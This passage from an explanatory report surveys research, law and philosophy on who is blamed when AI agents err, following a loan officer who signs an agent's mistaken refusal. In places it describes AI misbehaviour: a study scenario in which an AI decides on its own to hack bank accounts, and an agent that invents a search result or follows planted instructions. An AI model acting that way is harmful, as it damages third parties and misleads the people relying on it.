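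| Study (people) | The team's mistake | Whose share | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | Discriminatory lending | One's own | 48 | 41 |
| 2 (602) | Falsified client finances | An employee's | 65 | 51 |
| 2 (same people, split) | Wrong file numbers | An employee's | 65 | 54 |
| 3 (296) | Loans too big to repay | One's own | 59 | 48 |
| 4 (601) | Discriminatory lending | One's own | 56 | 45 |
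| 4 (same people, split) | Discriminatory lending | "Jo's" | 64 | 55 |

The human's share of the blame was between 7 and about 14 points higher with an AI teammate. In standard deviations, the usual way to compare effects across studies, the differences ranged from 0.24 in Study 1, which is small, to 0.71 for the falsified finances. The increase was nearly the same for a trivial filing error as for fraud.

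People who shared the mistake with a human colleague gave themselves less than half of the responsibility in all three first-person versions, so they were already pushing some of it onto the colleague. This makes it a little less remarkable than Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people took blame onto themselves when they could have blamed a machine. Part of the effect may be that people working with an AI have no colleague to blame, and in Study 1 they still took slightly less than half of the responsibility. Answers also varied more with an AI teammate. In the fraud version, the spread was about twice as wide, so a fair number of people probably put most of the responsibility on the software despite the average of 65.

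Nyilasy and colleagues explain the shift by perceived autonomy, meaning how free each team member seems to have been to act otherwise. People think of an AI system as bound by its instructions, training data and assigned role, so the employee looks like the only one who could have questioned or overruled the decision. In Study 2, participants rated the employee as much more autonomous than the AI. A statistical analysis attributed 5.3 of the 12.2 points of extra responsibility to this perception.

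Two other explanations had less support. Working with an AI didn't make people feel noticeably more threatened in their self-worth, and those who did feel threatened took less responsibility. People thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but how much of a mind they saw in their teammate didn't predict how they divided responsibility.

The evidence for autonomy is still only a correlation. Participants rated autonomy after they assigned responsibility, so some of them may have called the employee free because they had just blamed her. Nyilasy and colleagues also didn't preregister the studies by publicly committing to their predictions and analyses in advance. All the mistakes were imaginary, and the slider didn't let participants blame the bank, the software company or the manager who had set up the team.

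The setting closely resembles the baker's bank, but the AI in these scenarios is a teammate whose role is unspecified. An AI agent that has visibly carried out a hundred steps by itself might seem more autonomous. Nyilasy and colleagues expect that the effect could reverse when people see the AI as having broad delegated authority.

### When the machine hands over

Avery studied handoffs, in which a machine passes control or a decision to a person. Thirty people eligible for jury service in the United States read sixteen short reports of accidents with a partly self-driving car. In each report, the AI told the human driver to take over before the crash. Avery varied how hard the situation was, how out of practice the driver was, and whether the crash came moments after the handoff or half an hour later. Participants rated fault from 0, "definitely the human driver", to 100, "definitely the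 AI".

The average was 12.5. It was the same when Avery asked a new group of thirty about the AI's developers instead, and only slightly higher (15.4) when he asked another thirty about the company. A further 35 people answered the question in several wordings, including who caused the accident, who deserved the blame and who should be legally liable, and they blamed the driver in every version.

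Avery calls this tendency "fumble bias", but the car results alone don't establish a bias. The driver was driving when the crash happened, and in some reports had been for thirty minutes. No version had one human hand the wheel to another, so we can't tell how much of the blame was due to a machine being involved.

His second experiment includes that comparison. Its 130 participants read about a judge setting bail for a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault. The judge followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The man couldn't pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped, and auditors later suspected racial bias. For half of the participants the recommendation came from an AI, and for the other half it came from a human expert whom Avery described in the same words. On a scale from 0 (the judge was at fault) to 100 (the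 adviser was at fault), the average was 37.6 with an AI adviser and 46.8 with a human one. The judge therefore got more of the blame for following a machine, but the difference was only 0.41 standard deviations, far less dramatic than the figures for the cars.

This judge is the closest match to the loan officer in Avery's studies. She has the formal authority to decide, the AI's advice may be only one factor, and judges in her jurisdiction rarely depart from it. But the AI makes a single recommendation, so applying the result to the end of an agent workflow goes beyond what the studies tested.

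Avery thinks people blame the human because they don't regard a machine as capable of moral wrongdoing. His participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and they tended to assign more fault to those they rated higher. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Nyilasy and colleagues, whose questions about the teammate's mind included whether it could tell right from wrong. Neither study varied the machine's apparent moral capacity while holding its freedom of action constant, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

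In a follow-up with eighty people, half first read an explanation of why people perform badly after a handoff, such as their tendency to trust the machine too much and to lose skills they seldom use. With this explanation, the average rose from 38.3 to 49.4, almost an even split. The explanation included the blunt claim that handoffs set people up for failure, which comes close to telling participants what to answer. Still, the result suggests that some of the blame comes from people not knowing how hard the human's job was, and a lawyer could explain that in court.

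### When people blame the machine more

Carro and Lagnado (2026) found the opposite in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In their basic scenario, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. They rated each party on a separate scale, so blaming the AI more did not require blaming the user less.

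The researchers then varied who set the goal, who decided to hack and who carried it out, with at least fifty participants for each version. These are the average ratings for blame:

| Set the goal | Decided to hack | Did the hacking | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Human | AI | AI | 50 | 74 |
| AI | AI | AI | 49 | 73 |
| AI | AI | Human | 87 | 57 |
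| AI | Human | Human | 94 | 26 |

People mostly blame whoever decided to hack, human or AI. But when a person hacks because an AI told them to, the person gets more blame than the AI. People also judge a human more harshly than an AI for the same choice. A human who decided to hack scored 94 for blame, compared with 74 for an AI. Even when the AI came up with the goal and the method by itself, its user scored 49 for doing little more than talking to it.

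The scenario in the table's second row is closest to the way AI agents work. It suggests that the loan officer should get fairly little of the blame, because the agent settled for the closest match. But the officer signed the refusal, while the user in the scenario never saw or approved the hacking. Hacking is also an obvious crime, and people may not give an AI 74 points of blame for a careless search of a court register, which is just poor work.

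Perceived autonomy can explain much of the conflict with the bank-team experiments. Nyilasy and colleagues did not tell participants what the AI did, and participants assumed it had been following orders. Carro and Lagnado told their participants that the AI chose the method, and those participants blamed it. Carro and Lagnado also varied the AI's autonomy directly instead of asking about it afterwards, so their study is stronger evidence that autonomy matters. However, the AI got no more blame for choosing both the goal and the method than for choosing the method alone.

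Earlier research is also mixed. In the studies that Carro and Lagnado review, people blamed self-driving cars more than the humans involved, and held AI systems more responsible than their human partners in everyday collaboration. In a farming scenario, people blamed a robot less than a human or a company that had made the same decision. In healthcare, people blamed humans and AI systems about equally. The results on cars seem to contradict Avery's, but the drivers in his study had all been told to take the wheel.

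### Developers, IT staff and the board

A story that mentions only a human and a machine leaves out everyone who built, bought or managed the machine. Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and blamed the user less than when the story had no developer. Their judgments of the AI barely changed.

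Similarly, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28 when the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, although the user had done the same thing. If this carries over to the baker's bank, an incident report that describes four agents and what each one did would leave the officer with less blame than a report that refers to "the system".

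*In the loop, out of sync*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, describes two experiments with 780 people. In the scenario, a hospital AI system that sorts patients by urgency wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

The first experiment varied the nurse's role. In one version the AI's decisions took effect only if the nurse authorised them, in another the nurse could step in when necessary, and in the last the nurse had no part in them. Participants' ratings of all four parties were about the same in the first two versions, although regulators and scholars emphasise the difference between authorising decisions and supervising them. Removing the nurse altogether had a very large effect, shifting the ratings of the nurse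 by more than 1.39 standard deviations and those of the IT staff and the board by more than 0.73, presumably because responsibility moved from the nurse to them.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a sign-off, though the triage system makes one classification and isn't an AI agent in the sense used here. If people think about loans in the same way, the bank could protect its officer from blame only by removing her from the process completely. Taking away her button and asking her to monitor the workflow instead wouldn't be enough.

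The second experiment varied how well the hospital had set up control of the system. Good control meant that the system responded to the considerations that the people in charge would find decisive, and that at least one person understood its abilities and limits. Poor control changed the ratings of the IT staff and the board but not those of the nurse, and the abstract describes blame as moving up the chain of decisions. The shift was small, accounting for roughly 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board.

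So participants could blame the board more without blaming the nurse less. This differs from Carro and Lagnado's result when they added the developer, possibly because the hospital story named all four parties in every version. People may blame the user less when they learn that a developer exists, but not when they learn that a board they already knew about did its job badly. If so, it would matter a great deal in the baker's case whether anyone mentions the manager who set the quota of sixty files.

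### Disagreeing with the machine

When an AI reads a medical scan, its finding is recorded beside the doctor's, and a jury may later see both. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions differed in whether an AI had also read the scan and what it had found. When the AI had flagged the problem the radiologist missed, 72.9% found against the radiologist, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by the radiology AI company AZmed. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, said that missing something an AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

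The AI can also reduce the blame placed on the doctor. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had missed the problem too. They were also more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates, perhaps because dismissing a warning looks less careless when the software is known to raise false alarms.

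A follow-up experiment by the same team changed only how the radiologist worked. The AI flagged a brain scan as abnormal, and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of the mock jurors blamed a radiologist who looked at the scan once, and 53% blamed one who looked twice. The mistake and the harm were the same, so the 22-point drop came from the visible extra effort. A loan officer who opened the court record and still missed the wrong name might also be blamed less, but extra checks take time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for using the AI.

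Treatment decisions are more complicated because an AI may recommend nonstandard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which a patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged physicians less liable if they had accepted advice to give standard care. They did not show similar leniency to physicians who rejected advice to give nonstandard care, even though most colleagues would have done the same.

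Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, report that the American experiments suggest lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's advice. Lawyers had generally worried that doctors would get into trouble for following it. The paper also points out that in some legal systems court-appointed experts determine liability, and experts may see the matter differently. Even in the United States, real jurors hear both sides and argue with one another, while the participants in these experiments read a short description alone.

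The results are compatible with Avery's. His judge got more blame for following an AI than a judge who followed a human expert, while the radiologists who agreed with the AI got less blame than those who contradicted it. A professional can be worse off with a machine as an adviser than with a human, but still better off agreeing with the machine than contradicting it. If the same is true of loans, an officer who overrules a correct refusal and loses the bank's money is in more trouble than one who signs a mistaken refusal.

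### How responsible the overseer feels

Professionals are divided about who should answer for an AI's mistakes. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm. Another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility between the radiologist and the manufacturer.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel after overseeing a machine. Unlike Nyilasy and colleagues, they gave participants something to do. In this preregistered experiment, 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten problems, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two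 or one available, depending on the group. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a failure to think about.

People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everybody else, and felt that they had contributed less to it and understood less about the situation. Those with two, four or six actions didn't differ. Ratings of the drone's developer were the same in every group. Ratings of the AI differed between people with one action and people with six, according to the detailed results, although the paper's abstract reports no change.

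So two options made people feel as responsible as six did. The loan officer has two options, sign or refuse, so by this measure she might feel fully responsible for the baker. But the drone overseers had watched the flight and knew what had gone wrong, and until the last round, one of their available actions was always correct. Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this result by offering a "pseudo-choice", an option included only to make the overseer feel responsible.

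Everyone in the experiment, including people left with only one action, could also reject all the actions the AI had left them. Those with only one action did so in 22 of 700 decisions.

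## Who is liable under the law and professional rules?

An injured person tends to sue whoever is easiest to beat and able to pay. Even without a lawsuit, a licensing body may investigate a professional who signed off on an AI agent's work, or an employer may issue a warning. Supplier contracts often leave the loss with the customer. Legal writing on these questions mainly concerns software that gives a doctor one recommendation, not a workflow of a hundred steps.

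### How a clinician becomes a liability sink

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the usual arrangement in healthcare, in which an AI system makes a recommendation and a clinician decides. For instance, a diabetes system reads a patient's electronic record and recommends starting insulin. The clinician, who has also examined the patient, accepts the recommendation or makes a different decision. In its guidance, NHS England reserves the final decision for a healthcare professional and warns that this person may be legally accountable for it. The arrangement also suits suppliers, because a product that only supports decisions gets to market more cheaply and quickly than one that makes diagnoses.

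The clinician can now only say yes or no to the decision. She acts as a check on the machine or passes on its output, and has less opportunity to do what clinicians do best, which is to fit a treatment to a particular patient's wishes and circumstances.

She is also badly placed to check the system's recommendations. The system may be less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and she may know nothing about its training data. She could reach her own decision before looking at the recommendation, but that helps only when the two agree. If they disagree, she still can't tell whether she or the software has missed something.

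If the patient then comes to harm, the clinician is the easiest person to sue. Lawton and colleagues call her a "liability sink" because she absorbs liability for a recommendation she had little part in, as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine. Lawton heads clinical AI at an NHS trust, and the paper's list of competing interests describes him as "a potential liability sink".

Under English law, the patient would sue the clinician first because a claim against the developer is harder to prove. For a negligence claim against the clinician, the patient has to show that the clinician's care fell below a reasonable standard and caused the injury. Suing the developer means paying for expensive experts to find and prove a defect in software that even its makers may be unable to explain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 adds further obstacles. Software supplied without hardware appears not to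 count as a product under the Act. Courts judge whether a product was defective when it was supplied, so later updates don't count, and the producer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

A patient might instead accuse the hospital of training its staff badly. But that claim needs more evidence, and causation is harder to prove against parties further removed from the treatment. The clinician can ask the developer to share the damages under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. But she would have to prove that the developer was liable, which the patient found too difficult, and the supplier's contract may exclude such claims.

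This argument rests on legal doctrine rather than a count of lawsuits, and it largely leaves out a protection that negligence law already provides. A clinician who followed advice that any competent colleague would have followed has a good defence, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. American mock jurors have shown similar leniency when the advice was to give standard care. The clinician is more exposed when the software recommends something unusual, or when nobody has settled how much checking is reasonable, as is the case for AI agents.

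### When the employer pays

An employed doctor rarely pays damages personally. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for an employee's negligence if it is closely connected with the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. So one could argue that liability passes from the doctor, who is the accountability sink, to the hospital, and that this is roughly where it belongs, since the hospital chose the software and set the workload.

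But the hospital, as the clinician's employer, has to pay only if the claimant first establishes that the clinician was at fault, as Lawton and colleagues explain. The lawyers therefore focus on what the clinician did, and may hardly discuss the purchase of the system.

In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) answer the objection that employers pay for lawsuits by arguing that a lawsuit can harm a clinician professionally and personally even if it costs her no money. Her regulator can also call her to a fitness-to-practise hearing and strike her off the register, which ends her clinical work. Her employer cannot take that penalty for her. Software companies have no comparable professional regulator.

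In the United States, an insurer or hospital that pays a malpractice claim on behalf of a named physician must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank. Hospitals check that database before they let a physician practise, so the physician's next hospital will see the payment even though someone else made it. Some physicians are independent contractors, so the hospital may not be vicariously liable for them.

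Smith and colleagues add that developers who never face liability have little reason to make their systems safer than profit requires. This argument seems weaker for a large hospital group, which can change suppliers or demand a better contract, than for a small practice that buys whatever is on offer.

The loan officer's legal position differs from the doctor's. The baker's loss was purely financial, and courts in England and the United States are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for such losses. The baker might therefore struggle to win a case against anyone, including the bank. Any consequences for the officer are more likely to come from her manager than from a court.

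### Lawyers and invented citations

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and facts behind it. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court called this a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". The lawyer who signs may have a colleague or a machine do the research, but is still responsible for it.

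Courts began to apply the rule to AI in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). A New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. He wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague signed the filing without reading the cases. The judge fined both lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he criticised the lawyers for standing by the decisions after others questioned whether they existed. The judge also found that the colleague had made a false statement about a holiday, so he is an imperfect example of an innocent person caught by the rule.

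*Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) is a clearer example. A lawyer used his firm's AI platform to add case law to a motion, and eight of the nine decisions the motion cited did not exist. A federal judge in Wyoming fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined two other lawyers $1,000 each because their signatures were on the motion, although they had neither drafted it nor reviewed it before filing.

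Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained several hundred decisions by the end of 2025, but many involved people who represented themselves, so the total doesn't show how many lawyers were sanctioned.

These lawyers aren't very good examples of liability sinks, because they have far more control than a clinician has over an opaque recommendation. Anyone with a legal database can find out in a few minutes whether a decision exists, and a lawyer who can't check a motion can decline to sign it. A partner who had to sign all sixty briefs that a firm's agents drafted each day would be more like the loan officer. Rule 11 would still require the partner to make a reasonable inquiry, and a judge might not accept the volume as an excuse. The rule does generally make the law firm jointly responsible.

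### American rules on physicians and autonomous AI

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the state boards that license US physicians, advised in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. It also said that physicians should be ready to justify either following a recommendation or departing from it. Each board decides whether to adopt this guidance.

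*Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025), an article in Medical Economics, reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Texas at Austin call the physician's position "no-win". The researchers want hospitals to provide training and feedback, and lawmakers to clarify who is responsible when an AI tool contributes to a bad outcome.

Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI alone refuse care as medically unnecessary. A physician or another qualified professional must make that decision. The duty falls on the insurer, but the rule also ensures that every such refusal is made in a clinician's name. If an insurer has many claims and few clinicians, they could still sign off on refusals as quickly as Cigna's doctors reportedly did.

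The other Californian law, Assembly Bill 316, took effect in January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Losing this defence is important for agents because they are designed to choose steps without approval. If the baker sued in California, the bank could not defend itself by arguing that nobody had told the agent to accept the closest match.

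Assembly Bill 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and they can argue that someone else was partly at fault. The developer and the hospital can blame each other, and both can blame the physician, who also "used" the system and has lost the same defence.

### What an employer may punish

In an IBM survey of 8,800 employees, 43% said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. Asked about this figure in Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), Vanessa Lapointe, an employment lawyer at Borden Ladner Gervais, warned against equating blame with unfair discipline. Her caution is reasonable because the survey asked people how they felt.

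Lapointe thinks employers should treat AI like any other work tool. In her view, discipline is appropriate when a trained employee who knows the policy copies an invented fact from an AI tool into a client message without reviewing it, even if the company had approved the tool. The case is different if the employee followed the policy, used judgment and double-checked the information, but a mistake still got through. She advises employers to investigate before deciding and not to set fixed penalties for particular mistakes. An employer that never set out rules or trained anyone will find discipline harder to justify.

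The baker's officer fits neither of these examples. On paper, she broke a rule she knew about by signing a file without a proper review, but following that rule would have meant missing her quota. A fair investigation would have to establish who set the rule and the quota, and whether her manager knew that officers were signing unread files. If the manager knew and said nothing for months, the officer has a decent argument that the bank tolerated the practice.

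How much that argument helps depends on the country. British employers generally need a fair reason and a reasonable investigation before they dismiss an employee who has worked for them long enough to be protected. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for an unfair reason as long as it isn't an illegal one, such as discrimination. An American bank might not have to hear a loan officer's defence before firing them, even if the defence is excellent.

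A written AI policy can therefore both set out what employees have to check and supply the rule they turn out to have broken. In Lapointe's examples, an employee passes on a tool's answer containing a mistake that one careful reading might have caught. But in an agent workflow, a policy that only requires employees to "review the output" doesn't specify whether they should read the agent's summary or retrace its steps.

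### What supplier contracts leave behind

Suppliers have long described their software as an adviser. Smith and colleagues quote an IBM consultant on Watson for Oncology, a system that ranked cancer treatments: "Watson does not make decisions on what a doctor should do." If the software only makes recommendations, the doctor appears to be responsible for every decision, including the decision to follow a bad recommendation.

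This is harder to maintain for an agent that sends the letter or makes the payment itself, so liability depends more on the contract. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes the client bear the losses its AI agent causes. Terms of service for software agents similarly treat the agent's actions as the user's own.

A contract between a supplier and a hospital can't take away a patient's right to sue the supplier, because the patient never agreed to it. The contract can settle which of the two finally bears the cost. An employed professional is usually not a party to it either, so a disclaimer leaves the loss with her employer. A self-employed accountant or doctor who clicks "accept" has no employer to bear that loss. Disclaimers are probably most dangerous for people like her, although the writing on liability sinks mostly concerns hospital staff.

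### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides the duties for human oversight of "high-risk" systems between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it at work. These systems include software used to assess a private individual's creditworthiness. Software that assessed the baker's loan application would probably qualify if the baker trades as an individual, but perhaps not if the borrower is a company.

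Article 14, as the European Commission publishes it, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
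- stop the system safely

Article 26, also on the Commission's site, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial rules on internal governance.

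The loan officer's bank would have some trouble complying with these articles because, although she can refuse an output, her summary gives her little help in spotting an anomaly. Neither article mentions time or workload. A regulator could decide that "necessary support" includes enough time to read a file. The bank could answer that Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Nobody has tested either reading yet.

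The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, and warns that this is not enough. Being named on a chart doesn't show that a person has any training or authority.

Neither article places a duty on the overseer, so the Act shifts responsibility towards the developer and the employer. The Act could still count against her in a dispute. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely a person followed the provider's instructions. An employer that has trained its staff and kept good logs can show which instruction an overseer did not follow.

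These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices.

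The high-risk rules will apply to systems already in use by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that installs its agents in 2027 and doesn't significantly change their design might therefore avoid the oversight duties for years. The Omnibus also softened a separate duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but needn't guarantee any particular level of it.

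### Product liability from December 2026

The AI Act sets duties but doesn't provide compensation for injured people. The EU's revised product liability rules do, in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The Directive removes several of the obstacles that Lawton and colleagues found in English law. Software now counts as a product, with or without hardware. A manufacturer that still controls its software can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. An injured patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and the court will presume a defect if the company does not disclose it. A court must also presume the defect or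 the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

The provision on third parties may be the most useful part for a clinician. If a defective system and someone else's mistake together injure a patient, that mistake does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. The developer can't lower the patient's compensation by showing that the doctor should have caught the error, and it can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract.

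The patient keeps any right to sue the doctor for negligence, and national law decides whether a developer that pays compensation can recover part of it from her. Manufacturers also keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. The Directive gives patients a better alternative to suing the doctor, which may change whom their lawyers choose to sue.

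The Directive doesn't entitle the baker to compensation. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It covers lost money only when the loss results from one of these harms, and the baker's loss results from a refused loan. Even if the Directive did cover that loss, the defendant might be the bank rather than its supplier, because a company that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

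EU countries have to write the Directive into national law, and some are late. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The United Kingdom has left the EU, so the Directive doesn't change the English law that Lawton and colleagues describe.

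The main rules push liability in different directions:

| Rule | Towards whom? |
|---|---|
| English negligence law | The individual, with the employer usually paying |
| Rule 11 for US lawyers | The individual who signs, and generally the firm |
| US medical boards' guidance | The individual physician |
| California's rule on refusing care | The insurer, through a clinician who must decide |
| California's ban on the autonomy defence | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI |
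| Employer discipline | The individual |
| Supplier disclaimers | The employer, or a self-employed professional |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The developer |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The employer |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The developer |

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a companion law in September 2022 for claims based on fault, such as negligence. According to the European Parliament's page *AI liability directive*, courts would have presumed a causal link in some cases unless the defendant disproved it, and could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The proposal would have made it easier to sue developers and the organisations that use AI. It might also have helped people recover some losses that the product rules don't cover, where national law allows compensation for them.

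The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would drop the AI liability proposal, and formally withdrew it that October. The Parliament's legal committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*). The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that each country's law now generally governs fault-based claims over AI.

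The argument resumed in October 2026, after several incidents involving AI agents. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba said withdrawing the old proposal had been "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

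## Does the person who answers deserve the blame?

People may blame the loan officer, and her bank may discipline her, even if she doesn't deserve it. Most philosophers think a person deserves blame only if she had enough control over what happened (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what the action was likely to lead to (the knowledge condition). Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, trace both conditions back to Aristotle. A person isn't excused if she lost control through recklessness or was ignorant through negligence.

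### Control and knowledge at the loan desk

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) describes several philosophical accounts of control. On the simplest, people control an outcome if they intend it. On another, the act must come from the person's own way of making decisions, which must respond to moral reasons. The officer intended to refuse the loan, but not to refuse it over a stranger's debts. She also responds to reasons, since she would have stopped if she had known that the judgment belonged to another firm, a fact her summary left out.

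Habli and colleagues discuss a doctor in a similar position. AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London, recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The doctor makes the final choice and meets both conditions for it, but can't change how the system interprets the data and may not know why it recommends a dose. The system also has no record of some of the fluid a patient loses, so it might recommend more fluid for someone who is visibly waterlogged.

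A doctor can catch that error by looking at the patient, but the loan officer would have to open the court record. Habli and colleagues think professionals in this kind of arrangement face a dilemma. The AI adds little if they work out their own answers, and they have even less control and knowledge if they accept its advice blindly. The loan officer has time to work out her own answer for only sixteen of her sixty files.

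She didn't know about the false match, so the harder question is whether she should have known. Goetze contrasts two answers. Michael Zimmerman holds that people are to blame for ignorance only if it results from an earlier act they knew was wrong. George Sher holds that people can be to blame without noticing that they did wrong, if the ignorance comes from their own beliefs and habits.

Zimmerman would ask whether the officer thought it was wrong to sign unread files. She knew she was doing it, but she may have thought it was acceptable because her manager had set the quota. Sher would ask whether her habits explain the mistake. If a careful colleague at the same desk would have missed it too, the quota is a better explanation. If she had ten files a day and the court record were one click away, she would be much harder to excuse on either view.

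### When nobody meets the conditions

If the officer isn't to blame, perhaps nobody is. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. He describes situations in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but they can't predict everything a learning machine will do. In Krook's summary of the argument in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), society must either ban such machines or accept that no one is responsible for what they do.

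Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets. The commander sent it into battle but didn't choose this target, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame any of them. Since a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths, he concludes that armies shouldn't use these weapons. On this view, an army that uses them anyway can't excuse itself by saying that no one is responsible.

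The baker's case is a poor example of such a gap. The agent took the closest match because somebody had allowed it to, and anyone who has searched a register of business names could have predicted some wrong matches. A better example would be an agent that finds the court register offline and makes up a search result without being told to. Krook lists hallucinations, errors, misaligned goals and instructions planted by outsiders among the ways an agent can depart from what its user asked for.

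Some responsibility gaps may have little to do with AI. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces to questions about collective agency and the older "problem of many hands", in which an organisation does harm but no individual is clearly responsible. A bank that used no AI could have the same problem if one clerk copied down the wrong judgment and five others relied on it.

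Explanation and prevention can also be missing, as well as blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes a gap in culpability, where no one can fairly be blamed, from gaps in explanation and from an "active responsibility gap", where no one is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. The baker's bank may well have somebody to blame, such as the manager who set the quota. But nobody was in a position to stop the refusal on the day it happened, and blaming the manager afterwards wouldn't put anyone in a position to stop the next applicant's refusal.

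### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

People who deny there is a responsibility gap often look for an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is still to blame because they chose to drink and drive. In the same way, a company chooses to release an unpredictable agent.

Smith and colleagues apply this reasoning to developers of medical AI. They hold a person responsible for a consequence if that person acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. A company chooses to sell software to hospitals. It may not be able to predict a particular mistake, but it can predict that the system will make some and that clinicians will miss some of them, so Smith and colleagues call such mistakes "foreseeably unforeseeable".

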